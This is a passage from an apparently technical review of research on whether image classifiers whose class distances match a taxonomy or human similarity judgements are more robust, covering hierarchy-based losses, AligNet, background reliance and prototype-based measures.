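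Later tests have found similarly weak links. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to primate brain recordings or human behaviour. They then attacked the models with tiny image changes chosen to cause mistakes. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7 per cent under the weakest attack and had no significant link with robustness under the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks, especially those on shape and texture, predicted robustness much better.

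Robust models needn't resemble people either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which a pair of attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers they used matched people's choices only 49 to 51 per cent of the time. This is partly because of the design, since each person's choice matched exactly one classifier of the pair, so the average had to be 50 per cent. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that weren't used to generate the pictures agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

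A model that behaves like people on clear pictures may not do so on degraded ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) ranked models by how closely their errors matched people's and found that the ranking changed as the pictures became more degraded. Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, could match people well on normal or slightly degraded pictures but poorly on severely degraded ones. The paper argues that a model with human-like errors is easier to predict and therefore easier to trust. Since the ranking changed with picture quality, an auditor would have to test whether a model's errors are human-like under the conditions in which it will be used.

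### Predicting robustness without a taxonomy

Several studies from 2026 use measures based only on the geometry of the embeddings. If these measures predict robustness well, a taxonomy score has to improve on their predictions as well as on those made from accuracy.

One common measure is the effective dimension, which counts how many directions the embeddings really use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it equals

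(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The measure is 2 for two equally strong directions and 1.22 for variances of 9 and 1. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed it for 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. Its correlation with accuracy, after controlling for model size, was 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on ImageNet. Because these correlations are with accuracy itself, they don't show that the measure helps predict robustness once accuracy is known. Among eight language models, the correlation was −0.96.

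Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. By design, accuracy could contribute little, because every network's test accuracy was between 88 and 95 per cent. To measure how useful the embeddings were for new classes, they trained a simple classifier on them using CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The results varied widely, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted them poorly. Two measures of the cloud of embeddings that each class forms predicted them better: a version of the effective dimension, and a "utility" that falls when the network compresses a class too much.

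They then applied these measures to 20 ImageNet designs, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. In 126 comparisons on other datasets, choosing by the two measures gave the better set of weights 73 per cent of the time, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time across all the designs. However, using the measures nearly always meant choosing the older weights. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in about 67 per cent of the same 126 comparisons, so the measures added only a few percentage points.

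Neither measure was useful for every kind of change. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and corrupted the pictures with noise or blur, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. Anyone who claims that a score predicts robustness should therefore specify the kind of change. *LCA-on-the-Line* also keeps the classes the same, so its results don't show whether mild mistakes predict how well a model learns new classes.

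Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, studied corrupted and newly collected pictures, but mainly compared versions of a small network saved at different points in training. They linked each picture to its nearest neighbours within its class and computed two properties of the resulting graph. Torsion increases with the number of ways to connect all the pictures without a loop, and curvature increases as neighbouring pictures share more neighbours. Out-of-distribution accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.88 with torsion and 0.68 with curvature.

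Simpler measures did as well or better. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the embeddings and 0.93 for a measure of how unevenly they spread over different directions. Accuracy changes steadily during training, so almost anything else that does will correlate with it. Hazratian and Zia recommend their combined score only for choosing between versions from the same training run.

These predictors may partly reflect a common cause. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that models whose embeddings were more similar to human brain activity were also more similar to each other and generalised better. If good training improves all three, it could also raise agreement with a taxonomy without that agreement making a model more reliable.

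### One score for all pairs of classes

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, object to scores that pool all pairs of classes. They compare circuits, the parts of a network that produce its decisions for each class, between different kinds of pictures. In a robust network, the circuit for dogs should be similar in photographs and sketches, and different from the circuit for cats. Here are two possible results:

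| | Stable: dog sketches | Stable: cat sketches | Entangled: dog sketches | Entangled: cat sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog photographs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| cat photographs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the entangled network, the circuit for dog sketches resembles the one for cat photographs. The stable and entangled networks have the same four similarity values, so any score that ignores which classes are being compared, such as the average or the spread, is the same for both. Banerjee and colleagues instead subtract the average similarity between different classes from the average similarity within a class, which gives 0.8 for the stable network and −0.8 for the entangled one.

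The proof doesn't apply directly to the mean correlation, which pairs the model's distance between two classes, such as dog and cat, with the tree's distance between them. But the mean correlation doesn't compare a class with itself across different kinds of pictures. A model could place photographs of dogs and cats in perfect agreement with the taxonomy and still place sketches of dogs among the cats. Computing separate prototypes for photographs and sketches would reveal this.

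Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. Their circuit score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of picture. Accuracy on the familiar kinds was again a strong predictor, at 0.73. The correlation was only 0.14 for representational similarity analysis, the neuroscience method described earlier, but this is weak evidence about taxonomies because here the method compared each network with itself on different kinds of pictures.

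### From many models to one

An auditor usually wants to know how far to trust a single model, but even a strong correlation across models leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, the correlation on ImageNet-R is 0.88, yet the spread of accuracies around the prediction is still 47 per cent of their spread across all 75 models. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of the human judgements, the figure is 98 per cent, so knowing the score hardly helps. The audited model may also differ from all the models in the study, as a plankton classifier trained on a few thousand images would.

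A correlation across models doesn't show what happens when one model changes, either. Among Yadav's 52 classifiers, those with a higher effective dimension were more accurate. But when Yadav added noise to the embeddings of three trained networks, the effective dimension rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. Changing a model to increase its agreement with a taxonomy could likewise make it less accurate.

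To test whether agreement predicts reliability, researchers could extend the study by Chou and colleagues. They would train many networks on the same pictures without a taxonomy, varying the networks' design, settings and random seed. For each network, they would measure agreement for both prototypes and proxies, the untrained baseline, and the scores for a shuffled taxonomy. They would also measure accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar pictures and count severe mistakes per picture, so that extra mild mistakes couldn't improve the result.

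Agreement would pass the test if adding it to ordinary accuracy improved predictions of errors and robustness, both within each family of networks and for families left out of the original analysis. Researchers would need about 85 independently trained networks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 beyond what accuracy explains, and about 195 for a correlation of 0.2. Networks of this size take little compute to train, so the study is feasible. Even a clear positive result would not show whether better agreement makes a model more reliable, because researchers can test that only by changing the distances themselves.

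## Experiments that made the distances match the taxonomy

If better agreement with a taxonomy makes a classifier more reliable, training a network to agree with the taxonomy should improve its performance. Attempts from 2018 to 2021 usually made networks less accurate. A later attempt improved both accuracy and robustness, but it used human judgements instead of a taxonomy, and something else may have caused much of the improvement.

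### Fixing the class positions in advance

In *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, Barz and Denzler (2018) set out to improve image search so that a search with a picture of a poodle would return other poodles first, then other dogs, and only then unrelated pictures. They used the taxonomy to calculate a position for every class and trained a network to place each picture at its class's position.

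They define the similarity of two classes as 1 minus the height of their lowest common ancestor, divided by the height of the whole tree. In a tree of height 3, with "mammal" at height 1 and "animal" at height 2, the similarity is 2/3 for dog and cat, and 1/3 for trout and either of them. Each class gets a vector of length one, and the inner product of any two vectors has to equal the similarity of their classes. The algorithm places one class at a time:

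- **Dog** can go anywhere, so it goes to (1, 0, 0).
- **Cat** needs an inner product of 2/3 with dog, so its first coordinate is 2/3. A second coordinate of 0.745 brings its length to one.
- **Trout** needs an inner product of 1/3 with dog, so its first coordinate is 1/3. Its inner product with cat must also be 1/3, which requires a second coordinate of 0.149. A third coordinate of 0.931 brings its length to one.

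Each new class needs one more dimension. The angle is 48 degrees between dog and cat, 71 degrees between dog and trout, and 90 degrees between classes that share only the root of the tree.

The class vectors then stay fixed while the network learns to point each picture's embedding towards the vector of its class. The penalty is the CORR loss that Kim and colleagues later tested. In a second version, Barz and Denzler added an ordinary classification layer and gave its penalty a small weight. The table compares the accuracy of both versions with an ordinary classifier and with the center loss, which pulls the embeddings of each class together without using a taxonomy:

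| Training | CIFAR-100 (%) | NABirds, from scratch (%) | NABirds, pretrained (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary classifier | 81.4 | 33.4 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| taxonomy only | 79.9 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 49.0 |
| taxonomy and classification | 80.5 | 59.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| center loss | 76.8 | 56.1 | 61.7 | 70.1 |

On NABirds, which has only about 43 training pictures per species, using the taxonomy gives a large gain when the network is trained from scratch. Most of this gain probably comes from pulling pictures of the same species towards a common point, rather than from where the taxonomy places that point, because the center loss achieves most of it too. The gain disappears when the network is pretrained on ImageNet. On ImageNet, accuracy was almost 5 points lower than the ordinary classifier's, even with the classification layer. Part of this gap may come from other differences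 in training, since Barz and Denzler used an existing ordinary classifier instead of training their own.

Image search improved. The score for each search was the taxonomic similarity of the first 250 results to the query, as a share of the best possible score. On ImageNet, it was 0.71 for the ordinary classifier, 0.79 with the taxonomy alone and 0.82 with both penalties. The network had therefore learned the layout well enough to apply it to new pictures. But the score measures how closely the results follow the order that the training imposed, so the improvement doesn't show that the network had become more reliable.

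### Penalising distant mistakes more heavily

Bertinetto and colleagues found that the severity of mistakes had barely changed as ImageNet accuracy rose, which means newer networks had eliminated mild and severe mistakes at about the same rate. They suspected this was partly because few modern training methods used the relationships between classes. They proposed two methods that did, both of which changed the loss function to make mistakes milder.

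The first method, soft labels, gives related classes part of the credit. An ordinary training label is 100 per cent "dog" for a picture of a dog. A soft label gives each class *A* a share proportional to

exp(−β *d*(*A*, dog)),

where *d* is the height of the lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the tree. With only dog, cat, trout and rose in the tree and β = 5, the label is 81 per cent dog, 15 per cent cat, 3 per cent trout and 1 per cent rose. With β = 30, it is more than 99.9 per cent dog, so training is almost ordinary.

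The second method, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of a class into the steps that lead down to it:

*p*(dog) = *p*(animal) × *p*(mammal | animal) × *p*(dog | mammal).

The ordinary penalty is the sum of the negative logarithms of the three factors. Bertinetto and colleagues multiply each term by exp(−α*h*), where *h* is the depth of the category, so mistakes near the root get a larger penalty. If the network gives the correct class, "dog", a probability of 70 per cent, the ordinary penalty is 0.36 wherever the other 30 per cent goes. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.08 if it all goes to "cat" and 0.22 if it all goes to "rose".

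They tested both methods with ResNet-18 on 608 ImageNet classes in a tree of height 13. The last two columns give the height of the lowest common ancestor of the predicted and the correct class, averaged first over mistakes only and then over all pictures, with correct answers counted as zero:

| Training | Error rate (%) | Height per mistake | Height per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 31.6 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
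| soft labels, β = 30 | 31.7 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3 | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.2 | 32.3 | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 37.2 | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Barz and Denzler's method | 41.5 | 6.69 | 2.78 |

The settings that reduced the severity of mistakes most also lowered accuracy the most. With α = 0.5, the average mistake was 6 per cent less severe, but the network made 18 per cent more mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension between ordinary accuracy and hierarchical performance.

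The results were slightly better on a collection of 1,010 species, where soft labels with β = 30 lowered the height per picture from 1.07 to 1.03 without changing the error rate.

When Bertinetto and colleagues repeated the species experiment with a shuffled taxonomy, the networks were much worse at keeping their mistakes close to the right class in the tree they had trained on. A network can't simply learn any tree it is given, presumably because related species share visible features and randomly grouped ones don't. At several settings, however, networks trained on the shuffled tree made fewer mistakes overall than those trained on the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that the real taxonomy keeps a network from exploiting correlations that would fail on other pictures, but they did not test this on unfamiliar pictures, where such an advantage would appear.

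### More mistakes, but milder on average

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) objected in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that these networks had lowered the average severity of their mistakes mainly by adding mild ones. This is the weakness of the measure that was described earlier.

The figures in the table fit this explanation. Out of 1,000 pictures, the ordinary network got 316 wrong, at an average height of 6.97. The network with α = 0.5 got 372 wrong, at an average height of 6.58. The second network would produce these figures if it made all 316 of the original mistakes and added 56 new ones at an average height of about 4.4.

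Karthik and colleagues retrained the networks, counted the mistakes at each level of severity, and found that both methods left the number of severe mistakes roughly unchanged and added many mild ones. Averaged over all pictures, no earlier method clearly beat ordinary training. Soft labels had a small advantage on the species collection, but it disappeared once Karthik and colleagues prepared the pictures better. The ordinary network then had a height per picture of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for soft labels with β = 30.

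The hierarchy-trained networks' confidence was also less reliable. When a well-calibrated network makes predictions with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. On the ImageNet classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for the ordinary network and 59 points for the network trained on soft labels with β = 5.

Much of this gap probably arises because the soft labels train the network to be underconfident. With 608 classes and β = 5, the correct class gets at most 20 per cent of a soft label, so a network that learns the labels perfectly never gives any class more than 20 per cent confidence. Rescaling the confidences reduced the gap to 10.9 points, still far larger than the ordinary network's. Hierarchical cross-entropy produced a smaller gap of 6.3 points at α = 0.6, which rescaling reduced to 3.3.

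Karthik and colleagues proposed leaving the network alone and changing only how it chooses an answer. For each possible answer *k*, they add up the tree heights between *k* and every class *j*, weighted by the probability of *j*, and choose the answer with the lowest total. Suppose a network gives a picture 40 per cent for rose, 35 for dog and 25 for cat, and the heights are 1 between dog and cat and 3 between either of them and rose. The expected height is

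- 0.6 × 3 = 1.80 for rose
- 0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.45 for dog
- 0.35 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.55 for cat.

The rule chooses dog because the picture probably shows an animal. If one class has a probability above 50 per cent, the rule always chooses it. Networks often assign one class a probability that high, so the rule changed few first guesses and reduced their average severity only slightly. But it brought the first 5 and the first 20 guesses much closer to the correct class in the tree, with very little loss of accuracy.

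This rule can make a network's mistakes less severe, as judged by the taxonomy. It doesn't move any embedding or proxy, so the class distances match the taxonomy exactly as well as before.

### AligNet: training on human judgements

These older experiments used small networks and measured performance mostly on pictures like those in the training set. The strongest evidence that changing the distances can improve robustness comes from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025). Their method, AligNet, uses people's answers to an odd-one-out task rather than a fixed taxonomy. In this task, people choose which of three pictures fits least well with the other two.

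*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

AligNet has three steps:

1. **Train a teacher.** The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a large version of SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained a linear map on top of it, using 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and the estimated limit is 66.7 per cent because people disagree with each other.
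2. **Produce more judgements.** They sorted the ImageNet training pictures into 500 clusters and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher then gave a probability to each of the three pairs being the most similar.
3. **Train the students.** They trained other vision models to reproduce these probabilities. A second penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values, so that it would not forget what it had already learned.

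The probability that pictures *a* and *b* are the most similar pair in a triplet is

exp(*S_ab*) / (exp(*S_ab*) + exp(*S_ac*) + exp(*S_bc*)),

where *S_ab* is the inner product of their embeddings. If this is 2 for the fox and the cat and 0 for the other two pairs, the probability is 79 per cent. A student that puts the fox closest to the starfish gets a large penalty, and reducing it moves the fox towards the cat.

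The teacher is necessary because the human answers cover too few pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two of the students directly on those answers, the students nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet classes from single examples.

### How the distances changed

Muttenthaler and colleagues used WordNet categories to check how the training had changed the distances between pictures. In a standard ImageNet classifier, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, the lizards moved closer to other animals.

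The preprint of the same title, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), also describes a control experiment with a teacher that had not learned from human judgements. The table compares the two versions for the ImageNet classifier. It gives the change in distance in standard deviations, with the average change over all pairs as zero, so a negative number means that the pictures moved closer together relative to other pairs:

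| Example of a pair | With human judgements | Without human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| two golden retrievers | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| golden retriever and poodle | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| poodle and owl | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| owl and truck | +0.4 | −0.1 |

With human judgements, the changes followed the hierarchy at every level, although the students were never given the hierarchy. Without them, different kinds of animal still moved closer together, but pictures of the same breed moved apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the control network was more sensitive to superficial differences, such as whether a picture was in colour or black and white.

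People's judgements need not match a biological taxonomy. If most people pair a whale with a shark rather than with a cow, AligNet will move the whale towards the shark, which would lower agreement with the taxonomy. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgements vary between individuals and cultures and contain mistakes, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

### What improved, and why

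The students became better at several tasks:

- **Learning from one example.** Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For DINOv2, it rose 2.7-fold on a collection of pet breeds.
- **Unfamiliar subgroups.** The BREEDS tests train a classifier on some kinds of dog, for example, and test whether it recognises other kinds as dogs. Every student improved on all four tests.
- **Difficult photographs.** Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, and by 5.6 on average.

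The average gain across six versions of the ImageNet test was 2.6 points, but the SigLIP students became slightly worse on artistic renditions and corrupted pictures. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on the six tests was negligible or harmful. AligNet may therefore help the best current models less.

The students also learned from a larger model that had seen far more pictures, which alone could have improved them. In the control experiment, students trained without human judgements improved nearly as much at learning from one example. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that these gains are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". Human judgements added a small but statistically significant further improvement.

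Most of the gain in this task therefore didn't depend on the full hierarchical rearrangement. In the control version of the ImageNet classifier, the distances within and between breeds even changed in the opposite direction. Randomly drawn triplets gave consistently worse results than triplets based on clusters.

The human judgements may have contributed more to the gains on BREEDS. The teacher also improved when Muttenthaler and colleagues trained it on the AligNet triplets, and some students outperformed it on one of the tests. A model can't learn anything new about pictures by copying itself, so something else in the procedure must have helped.

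But BREEDS is an unusually favourable test for AligNet. Moving poodles closer to Dalmatians makes it easier to recognise a poodle as a dog after training on Dalmatians, so the gain follows almost directly from the change in distances. The AligNet triplets also came from all the ImageNet classes, including the breeds that BREEDS withholds from its training set. ImageNet-A is a better test of robustness, but we can't tell from the control in the one-shot learning experiment how much of the gain on ImageNet-A came from human judgements.

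Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a network from random weights on the triplets alone. It agreed with people's odd-one-out choices almost as well as the other students did. But when it learned the ImageNet classes from one example each, it was only about 27 per cent accurate, compared with 56 per cent for a SigLIP network of the same size. So a network can learn to judge similarity much as people do and still be poor at classifying images.

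### Follow-up work in 2026

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with the models they started from. The AligNet models predicted people's odd-one-out choices more accurately (57.9 per cent compared with 48.0). They also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects (an average correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.35). The comparison supports the claim that AligNet makes models more similar to people, but it doesn't test whether AligNet makes them more robust. No independent team seems to have repeated the robustness experiments yet.

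The effect may also depend on the type of network. All the students were vision transformers, while most of the earlier taxonomy experiments used convolutional networks. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) tested a procedure for making networks attend to the same parts of a picture as people do, which is a different goal from matching similarity judgements. The procedure succeeded with a vision transformer but failed with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. ResNet-50's correlation with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent.

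Closer agreement with people may also make a model easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked 377 people to interpret individual features of six vision transformers, for example by clicking on the part of a new picture that a feature would respond to. People did better with models whose embeddings reflected broad human categories. How well a model performed on other tasks made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that moving the classes would make a model easier to understand, because the study compared only six models and did not change any of them to test this.

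### After training, a high score is weaker evidence

A test result is evidence of reliability only if reliable and unreliable networks tend to get different results. Suppose that, without being trained to match the taxonomy, 60 per cent of reliable networks and 20 per cent of unreliable ones pass a taxonomy test. A pass then triples the odds that a network is reliable. If developers train all the networks to match the taxonomy and 95 per cent of both groups pass, a pass doesn't change the odds.

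Barz and Denzler's method is the extreme case. Its proxies are fixed, like those of Kim and colleagues, so the proxy score doesn't measure what the network has learned. Even the arrangement of its pictures can mislead. The ImageNet network trained on the taxonomy alone arranged pictures in closer agreement with the taxonomy than the ordinary classifier did, but it recognised far fewer of them. Agreement also rose as accuracy fell when Schwalbe and colleagues moved the embeddings of trained models towards a taxonomy.

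Training can make a taxonomy a less independent test even when the taxonomy isn't the training target. AligNet trains models on people's judgements rather than on WordNet, but both separate animals from vehicles. A high WordNet score for an AligNet model is therefore partly a result of its training. The same problem arises if developers train many networks in the ordinary way and release the one with the highest taxonomy score.

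An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developers used the taxonomy, or anything closely related to it, to train or select the model. If they did, the auditor can test classes left out of that training. This is a demanding test, since Barz and Denzler acknowledge that their embeddings are specific to the training classes and that new classes remain a problem. A failure on the original classes would still suggest that the training had not worked.

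The most direct option is to measure what the taxonomy score was supposed to predict, namely the classifier's errors and its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Reznik and colleagues argue similarly about the opposite inference, saying that researchers should test directly whether a model categorises things as people do rather than infer it from the model's robustness.

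## How a model can pass for the wrong reasons

Even a network not trained to match a taxonomy can match it for reasons unrelated to the objects in its pictures. People often photograph dogs and cats indoors and roses in gardens, so a network that uses only the background can pass the dog-cat-rose test.

Suppose a network's embedding is a single number, 1 for an indoor picture and 0 for an outdoor one. If 60 per cent of the dog pictures, 80 per cent of the cat pictures and 5 per cent of the rose pictures show an indoor scene, the prototypes are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.05. The dog is then 0.2 from the cat and 0.55 from the rose, as the taxonomy requires. But the network gives a dog and a cat on the same sofa the same embedding, and it classifies every outdoor picture of a dog as a rose.

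### Objects on other classes' backgrounds

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how much real networks depend on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, painted over the holes with an image-filling program, and checked the results by eye. This gave them 1,137 empty backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes.

They also needed to measure how far apart two classes are. They took the proxies of ten ImageNet classifiers, five vision transformers and five convolutional networks, and computed the cosine distance between every pair of classes in each classifier. They then put the ten tables of distances on a common scale and averaged them.

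When Bersch and colleagues gave six representative models the empty backgrounds, the models named the missing object correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 0.1 per cent. Across all 35 models in the study, 25.5 per cent of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 2.9 per cent after shuffling the class labels. Some backgrounds may still have contained faint traces of the object, but the more likely explanation is that related classes tend to appear in similar places. A network that used only backgrounds would therefore get part of the taxonomy right.

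The models relied mainly on the objects. With the object on a plain black, white or noisy background, accuracy was only about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures. Part of that drop may be because such pictures look unusual.

For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted up to four cut-outs of every class at random positions onto each of 260 backgrounds, producing 953,862 pictures. For example, a television might appear in a forest where a bird had been. They then compared accuracy with the distance between the pasted object's class and the class of the object originally shown against that background.

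In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew. From the 25 nearest classes to the 25 most distant, it dropped by an average of 14.5 points, with a range of 9 to 19 across models. Some of this drop occurred because some cut-outs were easier to recognise than others. After adjusting for that, and for the background and the object's size and position, Bersch and colleagues still found a drop of 9.9 points.

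The decline in accuracy with distance is an average over 260 backgrounds, and on 76 of them accuracy tended to rise instead. The strongest declines were mostly in natural scenes, while the exceptions were more often places such as rooms and roads. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about which objects belong there, but they haven't tested this.

### Which distances predicted the drop

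Eight of the ten classifiers that supplied the distances were also among the 35 models, so the result could be partly circular. However, models from unrelated families still lost 13.3 points on average. Bersch and colleagues also tried distances from DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, three networks trained on pictures without labels. They trained a new classification layer on each network's embeddings and used that layer's proxies to compute the distances. They also compared classes directly in DINOv2's embeddings by matching each picture in one class to the most similar picture in the other.

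| Source of the distances | Rank correlation with the ten-classifier average | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ten classifiers | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| DINOv1, proxies | 0.25 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2, proxies | 0.24 | 10.2 |
| MAE, proxies | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| DINOv2, best-matching pictures | 0.43 | −2.2 |

All the distances based on proxies predicted a drop, but those based on matching pictures did not, even though they agreed better with the ten-classifier average than DINOv2's proxies did. A rank correlation between two tables of distances therefore does not reliably show whether they predict the same errors, and the mean correlation with a taxonomy may have the same weakness.

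Accuracy also did not drop steadily when Bersch and colleagues sorted the same pictures by path length in WordNet. It fell at first and then rose again. If the classifiers' distances had followed WordNet's order exactly, the two orderings would have produced much the same curve. So the classifiers' arrangement of the classes contains information about these errors that WordNet lacks, and a test based on WordNet would count at least some of it as disagreement. Moving the classes into WordNet's order could improve the test score without making the network any less dependent on backgrounds.

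Path length is unreliable in an uneven tree, so the WordNet curve warrants some caution. The longest paths lead to the most finely divided classes, such as dog breeds, so accuracy at long distances depends partly on how easy those classes are to recognise. Bersch and colleagues adjusted for differences in class difficulty in their main result, but not in the WordNet curve. They also didn't check whether models that agree better with WordNet lose less accuracy on the wrong background, which would be the most direct test.

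### Similar distances from different features

Many features besides backgrounds can vary with the taxonomy. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) criticises the neuroscience method on which much of the taxonomy test's statistics are based. It shows that a network can produce the right distances with very little information about the objects themselves.

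In one experiment, researchers trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 pictures in the ordinary way and measured the distances between its ten classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to every picture, using a different position for each class, and chose the positions so that the distances between them closely matched the network's distances. For example, the pixel for dogs might be close to the pixel for cats and far from the one for ships.

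A second network, trained on these altered pictures, learned to use only the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and performed close to chance without it. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its distances matched those of the ordinary network almost as well as two ordinary networks' distances match each other. The match was much weaker when Dujmović and colleagues removed the pixel from the test pictures or trained the network with unrelated pixel positions.

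Another of their experiments is closer to the taxonomy test. They arranged the pixels by a small tree of categories, with humans and animals on one side of the main division and inanimate objects on the other. The network that learned these pixels matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. The match was significantly weaker when the pixels were at random positions. So a network can appear to see objects as people do when it uses a feature that merely follows the category tree.

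These pixels are artificial, and Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have found such a feature behind any published result. They also accept that the method can legitimately be used to compare a network with a table built from a clear hypothesis, such as one about brightness. A taxonomy is a clear hypothesis about how the classes are arranged, so a match shows that the network's distances follow it. But the taxonomy doesn't specify a visual feature, and fur, four legs, indoor lighting or an artificial pixel can each put the dog near the cat.

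Features that are easy to learn can dominate the distances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that had learned the same difficult rule looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that had learned only simple rules. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) includes a simulation in which similarities irrelevant to the task hid the relevant ones.

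Similar representations guarantee similar behaviour if the similarity is strict enough. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representations equivalent for reconstructing the whole input are also equivalent for any task based on that input. A correlation between distances is a much weaker condition, particularly when each class is reduced to a single vector.

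### Equal averages, unequal error rates

Reducing each class to a prototype causes a problem even when a network uses the right features. A prototype is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the pictures of a class scatter around it, and the error rate depends on that scatter.

Two hypothetical classifiers assign each picture to the class with the nearest prototype. To keep the arithmetic simple, the embedding is a single number, and both classifiers have their prototypes at 0 for dog, 2 for cat and 6 for rose. Both therefore place dog and cat closer to each other than either is to rose. The class boundaries lie halfway between neighboring prototypes, at 1 and 4.

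Now suppose the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The error rates are Φ(−1/σ) for dogs, Φ(−1/σ) + Φ(−2/σ) for cats and Φ(−2/σ) for roses, where Φ is again the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If σ is 0.4 in one classifier and 1 in the other, the rates in per cent are:

| Classifier | Dog | Cat | Rose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
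| σ = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| σ = 1 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 12.1 |

One classifier makes about 29 times as many mistakes as the other. Their prototypes are identical, so every score based on the distances between prototypes is identical too.

The same thing can happen with the embeddings of a large modern network. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, used DINOv3's embeddings of ImageNet pictures and classified them by comparing each embedding with the class prototypes. They then changed how the pictures scattered around each prototype while leaving the prototypes where they were:

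- With the original scatter, accuracy was 85.5 per cent.
- When they rotated the scatter of each class in a random direction, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.
- When they kept the original directions but enlarged the scatter more and more, accuracy fell towards 39 per cent.

The rotation removed all the errors because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions almost never points towards another class. In the original embeddings, though, the pictures of a class tend to scatter towards a few rival classes. Avidan and colleagues found similar patterns in language models, where the rivals were often related in meaning, such as "face" and "hand" for "head".

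They also rotated whole classes to destroy the relations between the prototypes. This hardly changed accuracy further, so they conclude that those relations play a minor role. However, they rotated the classes only after randomising the scatter, which had already removed the usual cause of errors. The relations could matter more in the original embeddings, where the scatter does point towards particular rivals.

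One improvement is to measure the distance between classes relative to their scatter. *Understanding Submodular Information Measure Based Objectives for Representation Learning* (2026) recommends the Mahalanobis distance when the aim is to measure how well classes can be told apart. For prototypes μ_a and μ_b, it is

√((μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b)),

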